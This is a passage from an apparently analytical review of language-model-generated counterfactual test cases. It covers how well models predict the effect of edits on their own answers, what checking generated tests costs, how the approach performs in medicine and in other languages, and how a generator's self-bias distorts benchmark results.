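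Kalyvas and colleagues also measured what share of the edited words fell in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label. On film reviews, averaged over prompts, this share rose from 33% for the smallest Llama model to 50% for the largest, and from 30% to 59% for Qwen. Asking the model for the important words first gave the highest share in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task.

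This prompt gave a lower flip rate than the basic prompt in only 9 of the 20 combinations, and six of those involved the three largest Qwen models, so the drop that the paper reports is not a general pattern. A similar prompt did more harm in the study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, where it reduced validity in 30 of 42 combinations. For Llama 3.3 70B, validity on decisions about people fell from 90% to 47%.

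Leaving the first answer visible while the model writes the edit seems to help, as long as the final check is separate. Kalyvas and colleagues got their highest flip rate this way in 12 of the 20 combinations.

### Too far or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues used tables for three yes-or-no predictions: whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education; whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; and whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. In one prompt, they asked the model only for an edit that would change its answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such edit and explained how to calculate distance.

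Each cell below gives the percentage of valid edits, followed by the average excess distance of those edits.

| Model | Income, any edit | Income, smallest | Houses, any edit | Houses, smallest | Heart, any edit | Heart, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100 / 0.16 | 50 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.42 | 40 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.50 | 32 / 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 / 0.15 | 52 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.38 | 19 / 0.05 | 100 / 0.34 | 19 / 0.01 |
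| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 / 0.11 | 67 / 0.02 | 100 / 0.37 | 18 / 0.07 | 100 / 0.47 | 23 / 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 / 0.14 | 15 / 0.03 | 100 / 0.41 | 10 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.30 | 25 / 0.01 |

When the prompt allowed any edit, the models usually changed far too much. To raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of everything else. When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to change the answer. The low excess distances in those columns overstate the models' performance because they cover only the edits that worked, and small edits tend to work on inputs that were already close to the threshold. Still, more than half of o3's successful small edits were the smallest possible.

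The failures do not seem to come from an unstable decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Difficulty with the distance formula cannot explain o3's results either, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials.

The models may instead have been unable to predict their own answers, or may not have tried. The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while editing descriptions of houses. In them, the model discussed what makes houses expensive but did not explicitly try to predict its own answer to the edited description. The researchers then prompted it to predict its answer for at least five candidate edits and adjust them accordingly. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and excess distance also rose slightly.

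### Why the results differ

Two of these studies asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a person in the United States in 2018 earned over $50,000. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that its edits were valid 67% of the time, while Mayne and colleagues found 100% or 15%, depending on the prompt. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues used fuller descriptions that included details such as occupation, and the valid edits changed only about 9% of the text. Mayne and colleagues' descriptions gave only age and education, so the model could easily replace most of the information about the person. Much of the difference between the results therefore probably comes from how large an edit each setup encouraged.

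Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, yet their largest models usually succeeded. Film reviews may be easier because a small edit can change the meaning a lot. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" alters few characters but makes the verdict much more positive, whereas adding 500 square feet to a house may not be enough to change the answer. The study measured how close each edited review was to the original, but not how close the nearest successful edit would have been, so it cannot show how many of the edits were larger than necessary.

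Model size matters most among small models. On film reviews with the basic prompt, Llama's flip rate rose from 3% at 1 billion parameters to 44% at 3 billion and 80% at 8 billion, but only to 82% at 70 billion. Mayne and colleagues, whose smallest model had 27 billion parameters, found no clear link between general ability and success.

Larger models mostly did better in Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' main results, although the researchers write that smaller models tend to do better. Within the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, including all six for Llama. Some of these figures are sensitive to the models' settings. Gemma 2 27B scored 23% on natural language inference at the standard setting and 73% when the researchers allowed a little randomness in its output.

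Models from 2026 can still mispredict how a simple edit to a prompt will affect their answers. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) used a problem in which Alex's weight works out to 498 pounds, and added a note that the dataset records it as 497. GPT-5.5 changed its answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10, but both had predicted that they would ignore the note. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was mostly right, changing its answer in 3 trials.

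Zeng and colleagues also scored 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. A score of 0 means a model did no better than a fixed rule that ignores the individual example, and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147.

### Would an outside generator do better?

A model might have privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an outsider cannot get from its inputs and outputs. If so, it should be better than an outside generator at finding minimal edits that change its answer. The available comparisons mostly concern predicting or explaining behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about this.

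In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of real prompt edits, teaching each to predict how edits affect its own behaviour and, in a separate run, the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In a related test, two models trained to predict themselves did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen only the conversation and the proposed edit. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but they did find a self-prediction advantage when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B.

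Other experiments suggest that a model can explain itself better than another model can. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after training, models explained their own behaviour better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. This included explaining which parts of the input affected the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the first model's behaviour, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

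When Zeng and colleagues used an outside generator to produce training data, they had to test its edits on the target model and send failures back for revision, as in *iFlip*. A model could revise its own edits in the same way. Testing the edits on the target model probably matters more than which model writes them.

Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline uses an investigator model to find the causes of another model's errors by experiment. Gemma-3-27B had wrongly described a function in a short program as returning values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The investigator tried several edits and found that renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

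A tester can also shrink an overlarge counterfactual by running edits through the model. In the loan example, a tester who knows that the model refuses at $42,000 and approves at $200,000 can try an income halfway between, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. This finds the $50,000 threshold in at most eight queries, provided that the answer changes only once in that range. For a text, the tester can restore the original words one at a time and keep each restoration that preserves the new answer. The result may not be the smallest possible edit, but it will contain fewer unnecessary changes.

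## How much does the method save, and does it work in a new domain?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues present FIZLE as a way to cut the cost of testing, and as suitable for new tasks and domains that lack data to train a generator. They tested neither claim. They don't report hours worked or money spent, and they ran all their experiments on well-known English datasets.

### What 1,000 tests cost

A tester may have to pay for:

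- training data for the generator, such as the sentence pairs behind Polyjuice
- writing, which means the tests themselves if people write them, or the prompts if a model does
- running the generator
- checking the labels
- interpreting the failures, which means working out why the target went wrong and what to do about it

For *n* tests, the total cost is

*C* = *D* + *W* + *ng* + *mrtw* + *bhv*

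Here *D* is the cost of training data, *W* is the cost of writing, and *g* is the price of generating one test. People check *m* of the tests, with *r* readers per test, each taking *t* hours at an hourly wage of *w*. A developer then spends *h* hours investigating each of *b* reported failures, at an hourly wage of *v*. Zero-shot generation removes *D* and reduces *W*, but the costs of checking tests and investigating failures remain.

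Running the generator costs much less than paying crowd workers. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose each test takes 500 tokens of input, for the instructions and a film review, and 300 tokens of output, for the edited review. At the rates on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in mid-November 2026, 1,000 tests would cost $0.20 with Claude Haiku 5.5, $8 with Opus 5.5 and $16 with Fable 5.2. Anthropic halves these prices for large batches that don't need immediate results. If Opus 5.5 also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each edit, its cost would rise to $48. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.65 per rewrite, so 1,000 rewrites would have cost $650.

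Labels would cost nearly 200 times as much as the $8 for Opus 5.5. For *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues gave each reader 15 edited texts, which took 45 minutes on average, or three minutes per text. At that rate, having two readers label each of 1,000 tests would take 100 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the labels would cost $1,500.

The three-minute estimate may be too high. Ninety people reading 15 texts each make 1,350 readings, exactly enough to cover every edit from one generation method twice, but the study reports results for two methods. Each person may therefore have read 30 texts, which would cut the total for 1,000 tests to 50 hours. Wu and colleagues needed only 36 seconds of human time for each of Polyjuice's inference edits. At that rate, 1,000 tests would take 10 hours.

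Whether the method saves work depends on how long it takes to check the generated tests. Gardner and colleagues' experts could write 1,000 tests in 17 to 50 hours for most datasets. A generated and fully checked set would need less human time than an expert-written one if checking took 10 hours, but more if it took 100, even with some time added for checking the experts' tests. Other tools have some direct measurements, such as AdaTest's fivefold gain in failures found per minute, but FIZLE has none.

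### Checking only some of the labels

In the earlier example with 10% wrong labels, the target appeared to fail 140 of 1,000 tests, but only 45 of those failures were real. Wrong labels hid another five real failures.

The table below compares ways of checking this set. The assumed costs are $120 for two hours of writing prompts, $8 for the generator, and $10 per reported failure for ten minutes of a developer's time. The comparison also assumes that two readers check each selected test, each taking three minutes at $15 an hour, and that they always reach the right label.

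| Tests checked | Reading time | Cost of reading | Failures to investigate | Real failures among them | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | $0 | 140 | 45 | $1,528 |
| 100 at random | 10 hours | $150 | 131 | 46 | $1,588 |
| Every reported failure | 14 hours | $210 | 45 | 45 | $788 |
| Every reported failure and 100 passes | 24 hours | $360 | 46 | 46 | $948 |
| All 1,000 | 100 hours | $1,500 | 50 | 50 | $2,128 |

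Skipping the check saves $210 on readers compared with checking the reported failures, but the developer then spends $950 worth of time on false alarms. Checking a random sample helps correct the target's overall score but leaves about 90 wrong labels in the set.

Checking only the reported failures costs the least, but it misses the five mistakes hidden by wrong labels. Checking everything would find them for another $1,340. This extra checking is better value when the target makes more hidden mistakes. If the target failed to detect half of the accidental label changes, 50 mistakes would be hidden, more than the 45 that show up as failures.

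The generator's price hardly affects any of these totals. Moving from Opus 5.5 to Haiku 5.5 would save $7.80, and one extra false alarm that reached the developer would cancel that saving. The reliability of a generator's edits is therefore a better reason to choose it than its price.

### Generating an edit or finding one

Explanations do not require correct labels, so running time matters more. *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon et al., 2023) measures the running time of two ways to estimate a concept effect, which is the change in the target model's output caused by changing one property of a text. If the property is the quality of service in a restaurant review, the first way is to have a generator rewrite a complaint about the waiter as praise. The second, called matching, is to search a collection of existing reviews for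 one that praises the service and is otherwise similar.

ChatGPT took 2.45 seconds to produce one edit, while the matching program found a review in 0.03 seconds. For 100 reviews, the times were 245.3 and 0.27 seconds. These times are the basis for the paper's statement that matching is up to 1,000 times faster.

The comparison somewhat overstates matching's speed advantage. The time for 100 generated edits is just the time for one multiplied by 100, whereas the matching program processed the reviews as a batch. A tester who sent many requests to the generator at once would wait less. The figures also leave out the preparation that matching requires. Gat and colleagues used ChatGPT to write edits for training the matching program, and the program also needs a collection of reviews labelled for the property in question.

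For most testing, the difference in speed is unimportant. A thousand edits at 2.45 seconds each take 41 minutes, even when run one after another. But explaining a million decisions at that rate would take 28 days, compared with about 45 minutes for matching.

Matching was also less accurate. Gat and colleagues compared each estimate with the effect of an edit written by a person. The average error, where 0 means perfect agreement, was 0.32 for zero-shot ChatGPT, 0.52 for matching, and 0.66 for choosing a review at random.

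In the same experiment, T5, a small model trained on pairs of original and human-edited reviews, had an error of 0.28 and took only 0.84 seconds per edit. ChatGPT had an error of 0.30 when its prompts included worked examples, which required only 12 human-written edits across four properties. Those dozen edits gave half the benefit of T5's training set. The examples helped less when the researchers averaged ten edits per review. ChatGPT's error was then 0.29 without examples and 0.28 with them, while T5's was 0.24. Still, there is little reason to use zero-shot prompting when a dozen good edits are available.

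### How new were the domains?

The three datasets in the FIZLE experiments had been public for years when OpenAI and Meta trained the generators, so those models may well have seen the texts along with their labels. They may even have seen edited versions, since Kaushik and colleagues published their rewrites of IMDB and SNLI texts in 2019 and Gardner and colleagues their IMDB contrast set in 2020. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not also test the method on texts too recent for the generators to have seen, so nobody knows how much any earlier exposure helped. Wang and colleagues used the same three datasets in 2026 to compare *iFlip* with FIZLE.

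Even if a generator was not trained on a particular review, it was trained on many others and has learned what people mean by "positive". This general knowledge is harder to rule out than exposure to the review itself, and it may matter more. Generators can do badly when the usual meaning does not apply, as they did on Nguyen and colleagues' classifier with reversed labels. A city's new categories for residents' messages could cause similar trouble. A generator has learned what makes a story "sport", but not whether this city sends a flooded cycle path to the roads department or the water department.

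Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the generator zero-shot, but the classifiers they tested were DistilBERT models fine-tuned on labelled data for each task. A developer with enough labelled texts to train a classifier can usually give the generator a few as examples, but a customer testing a purchased classifier may have no access to its training data.

Gat and colleagues ran a test on subjects that were new to the matching program but not to the target models. The target models detected stance, meaning whether a tweet supports or opposes something, in a public 2016 collection of tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The researchers wanted to know how the target's answer would change if the writer seemed to have a different age, gender or job. For a tweet about abortion, the matching program could choose only from tweets on the other four subjects.

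Averaged over the variants of the test, matching had an error of 0.59, not much better than 0.66 for random choice. On restaurant reviews, the averages were 0.49 and 0.60. Zero-shot ChatGPT had an error of 0.39 on the tweets, but the restriction didn't affect it because it didn't choose from a collection. It only had to edit tweets about some of the most discussed subjects on the internet.

The reference edits for this test came from GPT-4, so the error measures how closely ChatGPT agreed with another OpenAI model, not with people. GPT-4 also supplied new stance labels, and it applied them differently from the original annotators, even though the task was familiar and had only three simple labels. It labelled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original labels. More than half of the tweets that people had labelled as opposed became neutral. GPT-4 had rewritten most of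 the tweets first, which could account for some of the change, but Gat and colleagues attribute it mainly to GPT-4's tendency to choose the neutral label.

### Medicine

Checking the edits costs more in a specialist field, though the generator costs the same. If only clinicians could judge the edits and they charged $100 an hour, 100 hours of checking would cost $10,000.

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) avoided this expense in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* by using judge models. (The paper is unrelated to the CheckList paper, which has the same main title.) They gave six models 150 public questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. After answering a question, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a specified other answer correct, and then answer the changed question.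 A change was valid if it was plausible and limited and the model gave the specified answer.

One valid edit doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct loading dose of a blood thinner from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In an invalid edit, the model changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman. The judge rated this change as fully realistic, but it did not affect the answer.

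Only 228 of the 900 edits (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, had a validity rate of 63.3%, and no other model exceeded 25.3%. Medical training alone was not enough, since OpenBioLLM 8B had a rate of only 18.0%. Knowing the answers was not enough either, since a distilled DeepSeek model answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but produced valid edits for only 10.0%.

In 57% of the invalid cases, the edit did not change the model's answer. In another 26%, the answer changed, but the edit altered more of the case than necessary. A label-flip score would have counted these overedited cases as successes and been about 45%.

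These results are a reason for caution about medical edits, but they do not directly test FIZLE in medicine. The specified answer was the first option that differed from the model's own. For some questions, that option may fit only an entirely different illness, so no small edit could make it correct. The same model wrote the edit and answered the new question, so a good edit could count as a failure because the model answered wrongly. No clinician checked the judgements, most of which came from GPT-4o mini.

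Asking a clinician only whether the edited records seem realistic does not help much, because a realistic record can still have the wrong medication attached to it. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a licensed expert tried to tell 50 original patient records from 50 altered ones and was right 45% of the time, about as often as by guessing. That is good evidence that the altered records look real, although they were lists of diagnoses, procedures and medications, which are easier to fake than a doctor's notes.

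*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studies systems that match patients to clinical trials. For one of its two datasets, a panel of five GPT-5 judges decided whether each patient was eligible for a trial, and a clinician checked a sample of those labels. A tester could use the same process to check generated edits. This would be a better use of a clinician's time, because the work would depend on the size of the sample, not of the whole test. The study also includes a test that needs no human labels. The system lists the conditions that its decision depends on, such as the stage of a cancer, and the test changes them to see whether the decision reverses.

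### Languages other than English

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* provides the broadest evidence on other languages. Three generators edited texts in six languages, following English instructions with one worked example, so the method was not strictly zero-shot. The target model was a multilingual version of BERT, fine-tuned on each of two tasks, natural language inference and sorting sentences into seven topics.

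Each cell below gives the percentage of edits that changed the target's answer, first for inference and then for topics.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-27B | Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 / 92 | 43 / 88 | 51 / 87 |
| German | 47 / 77 | 38 / 79 | 42 / 78 |
| Spanish | 49 / 73 | 40 / 81 | 45 / 83 |
| Arabic | 44 / 89 | 38 / 88 | 37 / 89 |
| Hindi | 40 / 90 | 36 / 81 | 41 / 85 |
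| Swahili | 38 / 85 | 34 / 87 | 34 / 91 |

On the inference task, every generator flipped more answers in English than in Swahili. The gap was widest for the largest generator, Llama3.3-70B, which flipped 50.9% of the answers in English and 34.4% in Swahili. A bigger generator therefore improved the English edits but not the Swahili ones.

The paper concludes that the European languages generally had higher flip rates, but on the topics task German and Spanish had the two lowest rates with every generator. Llama3.3-70B had its highest flip rate on topics in Swahili. This might be because its Swahili edits were good or because the target model was weaker in Swahili and changed its answer more easily, and the flip rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

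The researchers also had the generators write edits in English and then translate them. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the flip rate on German topics from 77% to 94% and on Swahili topics from 85% to 93%. On inference, it raised the rate in Swahili and slightly in Hindi but lowered it in German, Spanish and Arabic. Translation also changes words unrelated to the edit. On average, the translated edits were about 15% less similar to the originals than edits written directly in the language, which makes it harder to tell what changed the target's answer.

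The generators' most common mistake across languages was copying text instead of editing it. They also mishandled negation, produced inconsistent texts and mixed up languages.

These are still public datasets, and the inference texts in the other five languages are translations from English. A Swahili speaker writing to a local office would use different expressions and mention different things.

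### What a convincing test would need

The city with the new message categories would be a good place to test the method properly. The generator's training data cannot include messages that arrived after its training ended, or categories that officials have only just drawn up. The generator should get the same written definitions as the staff. The targets should include a classifier trained on the few messages staff have already sorted, and a language model that works from the definitions alone. The test should also cover messages the targets misclassify, which the FIZLE explanation experiments left out.

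Officials who do not know the intended category should label the edits, with "no clear category" as an option. For comparison, other officials should spend the same total time writing tests from scratch, and another version of the generator should receive a dozen examples. The researchers could then report how many distinct, confirmed failures each approach found per hour and per dollar, including the time spent on prompts and false alarms. They should also look for the same failures in a random sample of real messages.

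They could measure how much familiarity helps by running the same generator on old IMDB reviews and on film reviews from the past month. If it did much worse on the new ones, its results on public datasets would be a poor guide to other fields. Testing the method in a second city, with a different language and set of categories, would show whether the first result was a fluke.

Such a test would need about 430 edits per approach to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 10% wrong labels. If two readers each spent three minutes on every edit, that would take 43 hours of reading per approach and cost about $650 at $15 an hour, or $4,300 for clinicians at $100 an hour.

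## How do the generating model's biases distort the results, and can they be controlled?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a generator's existing biases may carry over into the tests it writes, and from there into the evaluation and any later work to improve the target model. They did not measure this for FIZLE, but other researchers have measured parts of the problem.

A generating model can distort the results by writing tests that are unusually easy for it, which gives it an advantage over other models taking them. It can also leave out situations and ways of writing that it rarely produces, so the tests don't show how the target model handles them. If it edits a text to change a person's gender but also makes the tone warmer, a tester may attribute the target's new answer to gender when the tone caused it.

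A model's advantage on tests it generated itself matters when the target is a general-purpose language model, especially when a tester compares several models and one of them generated the tests. The FIZLE experiments could not have this problem because their targets were DistilBERT classifiers, which generated none of the tests.

### Models tested on their own questions

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this advantage self-bias. They measure it by comparing a model's results on its own test with its results on a test that people wrote. Because tests differ in difficulty, they first divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. If *r*(*M*, *T*) is this relative score of model *M* on test *T*, then

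self-bias of *M* = *r*(*M*, test by *M*) − *r*(*M*, test by people)

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 60% on the human test and 66% on the one it generated. Its relative scores are 1.0 and 1.1, so its self-bias is 0.1.

Yuan and colleagues had seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. In mathematics, one model had a self-bias of 0.39, which accounts for more than half of the average, and the other six averaged 0.056.

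The human tests were an imperfect baseline for measuring self-bias. Some models did worse on almost every generated test than on the human one, and a statistical check suggested that they had seen the human test in training. Having seen the test raises a model's score on it, which hides the model's self-bias. It also raises the reference average, which makes the self-bias of models that had not seen the test look larger.

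To find the sources of self-bias, the researchers changed one part of the human test at a time. To test the effect of style, they had the model reword the human questions and kept the human labels. To test the effect of wrong labels, they kept the human questions and used the model's own answers as labels. To test the effect of question domain (the choice of subject matter), they used the model's questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and label them, as a stand-in for people.

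| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Total, measured separately | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong labels clearly matter most. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and puts 12 wrong answers in the answer key. If it repeats eight of those mistakes when it takes the test, it gains eight points for wrong answers. A stronger model that answers all 12 questions correctly loses 12 points. When o3-mini checked the generated mathematics tests, it marked about 12% of the labels as wrong.

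A similar problem could arise when a tester copies each text's original label, as in FIZLE. If a generator accidentally changes the correct label while editing and misses the change, it would probably miss it again when it is the model being tested. Newer generators presumably make fewer labelling mistakes than these models from 2024 and early 2025, which should reduce this part of self-bias.

Earlier experiments found a smaller effect. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models write and take tests for three tasks: recognising what a user wants, finding names in a text, and rating how similar two texts are. Their "bias factor", which requires no human-written test, is a model's lead over the six-model average on the test it wrote, minus its average lead on the other models' tests. The bias factor averaged only about 0.013 across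 the six models, on a scale where perfect performance is 1.

Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models favour their own tests and larger ones do not, but their figures support this for only one of the three model families, Mixtral. The smaller Mixtral model had a bias factor of 0.061, compared with 0.016 for the larger one, though most of the 0.061 comes from a single dataset of tweets. They acknowledge that the order was reversed in the GPT family, with 0.033 for GPT-4o and 0.019 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama does not fit the pattern either, because Llama 3 70B has a mean of −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama model's. The reported average of −0.095 for Llama 3 70B is actually the sum of its six results. The study is good evidence that self-bias can be slight, but weaker evidence that using a large generator avoids it.

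### Writing the test and grading it

Some tasks have no answer key, so a judge must grade the replies, and that judge may be the same model that wrote the test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two roles in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Kurdish. In the first condition, a model wrote 200 texts per language and a separate scoring program, MetricX, graded the translations. In the second, the model graded translations of texts that people had written. In the third, the model both wrote the texts and graded the translations.

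For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from 1 (best) to 3. Self-bias here is a model's average rank in its own evaluation minus its average rank in the other two models' evaluations, so a negative number means the model ranked better in its own evaluation.

| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
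| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Grading produced more than twice as much self-bias as writing, with averages of 0.35 and 0.15 of a place. Xu and colleagues argue that doing both amplifies the bias. Bias was higher than with writing alone, but only Claude was more biased when doing both than when only grading. The grading condition also used different texts, so the comparison is not exact.

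Using a separate judge may therefore remove the larger part of the problem, provided that the judge is neutral. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human labels and with six control judges, and reports that most judges favoured generators from their own model family. Choosing a judge from another family may not be enough, because *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback on students' work, argues that judges favour text that resembles their own, whoever wrote it.

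A judge's preference for its own model family does not always change the ranking. In *CSWBench* (2026), a test of stories that mix languages, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded twelve models, including themselves. *CSWBench* found some preference for the GPT family on one of two kinds of story, but removing same-family grades did not change the order of the twelve models. Using a judge from a different family is a simple precaution, and comparing its grades with a sample of human grades can show how much bias remains.

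Bias can also inflate every system's score without changing the ranking much. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied tests for search engines in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. People wrote 51 of the 82 queries in their collection, GPT-4 wrote 18 and the older model T5 wrote 13. Human assessors and GPT-4 both labelled how relevant each search result was.

In a statistical model of the results, using GPT-4's labels instead of human ones raised a conventional search system's NDCG, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, by 0.207. With human labels, using a query written by GPT-4 raised the score by 0.059. Scores from a generated collection therefore cannot replace scores on real queries. The order of the systems agreed more closely, with moderate to high correlations between generated and human evaluations.

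Rahmani and colleagues also report that GPT-4 favoured search systems built on GPT models, but this evidence is weaker. GPT-4's labels gave these systems an extra 0.032 on mean average precision, while the extra 0.018 on NDCG could easily be chance. The claim that GPT-4's *queries* favoured these systems depends on plots of results for 18 queries, because the statistical model had no term for that effect.

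### Having each model take the other's test

The simplest safeguard when comparing two models is a crossed design, in which each model writes a test and both models take both tests.

| | Model A's score | Model B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test written by A | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| Test written by B | 76 | 80 | −4 |
| Average | 79 | 79 | 0 |

A tester who used only A's test would conclude that A was 4 points better. Averaging over both tests removes the lead.

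The average is right only if both models have the same self-bias. Let *d* be A's true lead, and let *a* and *b* be the points that A and B gain on their own tests. Then

*d* + *a* = 4

*d* − *b* = −4

and the average lead is *d* + (*a* − *b*)/2. These equations show that *a* and *b* add up to 8, but not how the 8 points divide between them. If each model gains 4 points, the two are equally good. If A gains 6 and B gains 2, then *d* is −2 and B is actually the better model, although the averages are equal. Chance matters too. With 200 questions per test, it could easily move each score by five points.

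Using a test from a third model that is not being compared can help control for this kind of bias. Xu and colleagues had their three models write and grade tests for three other translators, Gemma3-27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B. All three evaluations produced the same order and nearly the same average ranks, except that GPT-4.1 ranked Qwen about a quarter of a place lower than the others did. The three models' evaluations agreed much less when they evaluated each other.

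*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) is a real example of a crossed design. GPT-4.1 wrote 13,914 short stories in which the narrator's two roles conflict. In one, a scientist has waited years for a week with a rare instrument, but the same week may be the last chance to make the pilgrimage to Mecca. The target model must choose a role, and its score measures how far its choices depart from always putting the more urgent situation first. A score of 0 means no departure, and random choice gives 50. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second set of stories and gave both sets to four models.

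| Target | GPT-4.1's stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.1 | 66.3 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that there is clearly no self-preference, because Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on both sets of stories and the order of the models did not change. That seems right for GPT-4.1, which gained no noticeable advantage on its own stories. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.8 points higher on its own stories, while no other model's score changed by more than 1.1. Its lead over GPT-4.1 grew from 1.2 points to 7.2, which is consistent with self-preference. The check therefore supports the order of the models more than the size of the gaps between them.

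Accurate labels may help explain why the order was so stable. In a sample of 300 conflicts from GPT-4.1's set, the majority of human annotators agreed with the urgency label in 98% of cases. This suggests that few labels were wrong, and wrong labels were the largest source of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Yuan and colleagues extend the crossed design to as many as seven generators. The models first share ideas for topics, reword each other's questions and use each other's answers to correct their labels. In mathematics, these steps lowered the average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the models' tests brought it down to 0.022. Pooling helps largely because each model contributes a smaller share of the questions, about a seventh with seven generators. When each model contributed equally, self-bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven.

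The last step gives more weight to generators whose results agree with the pooled results. It reduced self-bias in mathematics to 0.014, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and on the human test rose from 0.79 at the start to 0.94. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens, which costs little compared with checking the labels.

Averaging and weighting cannot reveal a blind spot that all the generators share. Suppose a tenth of real messages mix two languages, and neither A nor B ever writes such a message. If A scores 40 on these messages and B scores 70, and both score 79 on the rest, their true overall scores are 75.1 and 78.1. The crossed design would still show a tie. Weighting by agreement could make the problem worse, because if only one generator wrote mixed-language messages, it would disagree with the others and receive less weight.

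Averaging over several generators may not remove the distortion. Maheshwari and colleagues ranked six models on political texts with a measure that gives credit for finding part of a name. Even after averaging over all six generators, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.20 with the ranking on real data. The models' scores may have been too close to rank reliably.

### What generators leave out

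Human-written tests and real texts can expose gaps that several generators share. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill and colleagues (2025) had language models write new versions of two human-written reading tests. The generated questions often followed the rules of the original tests but were easier for models than the human-written ones. Checking whether each question was valid would not have revealed that harder ones were missing.

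Stereotypes can also narrow the range of situations a test covers. When Shin and colleagues gave their generator only the names of two roles, it put doctors almost exclusively in life-threatening emergencies, judges in courtrooms and telemarketers on sales calls. The paper includes three of these early stories about a narrator who is both a father and a judge. In two of them, the defendant is the narrator's son. GPT-4.1 put the role of judge first in all three.

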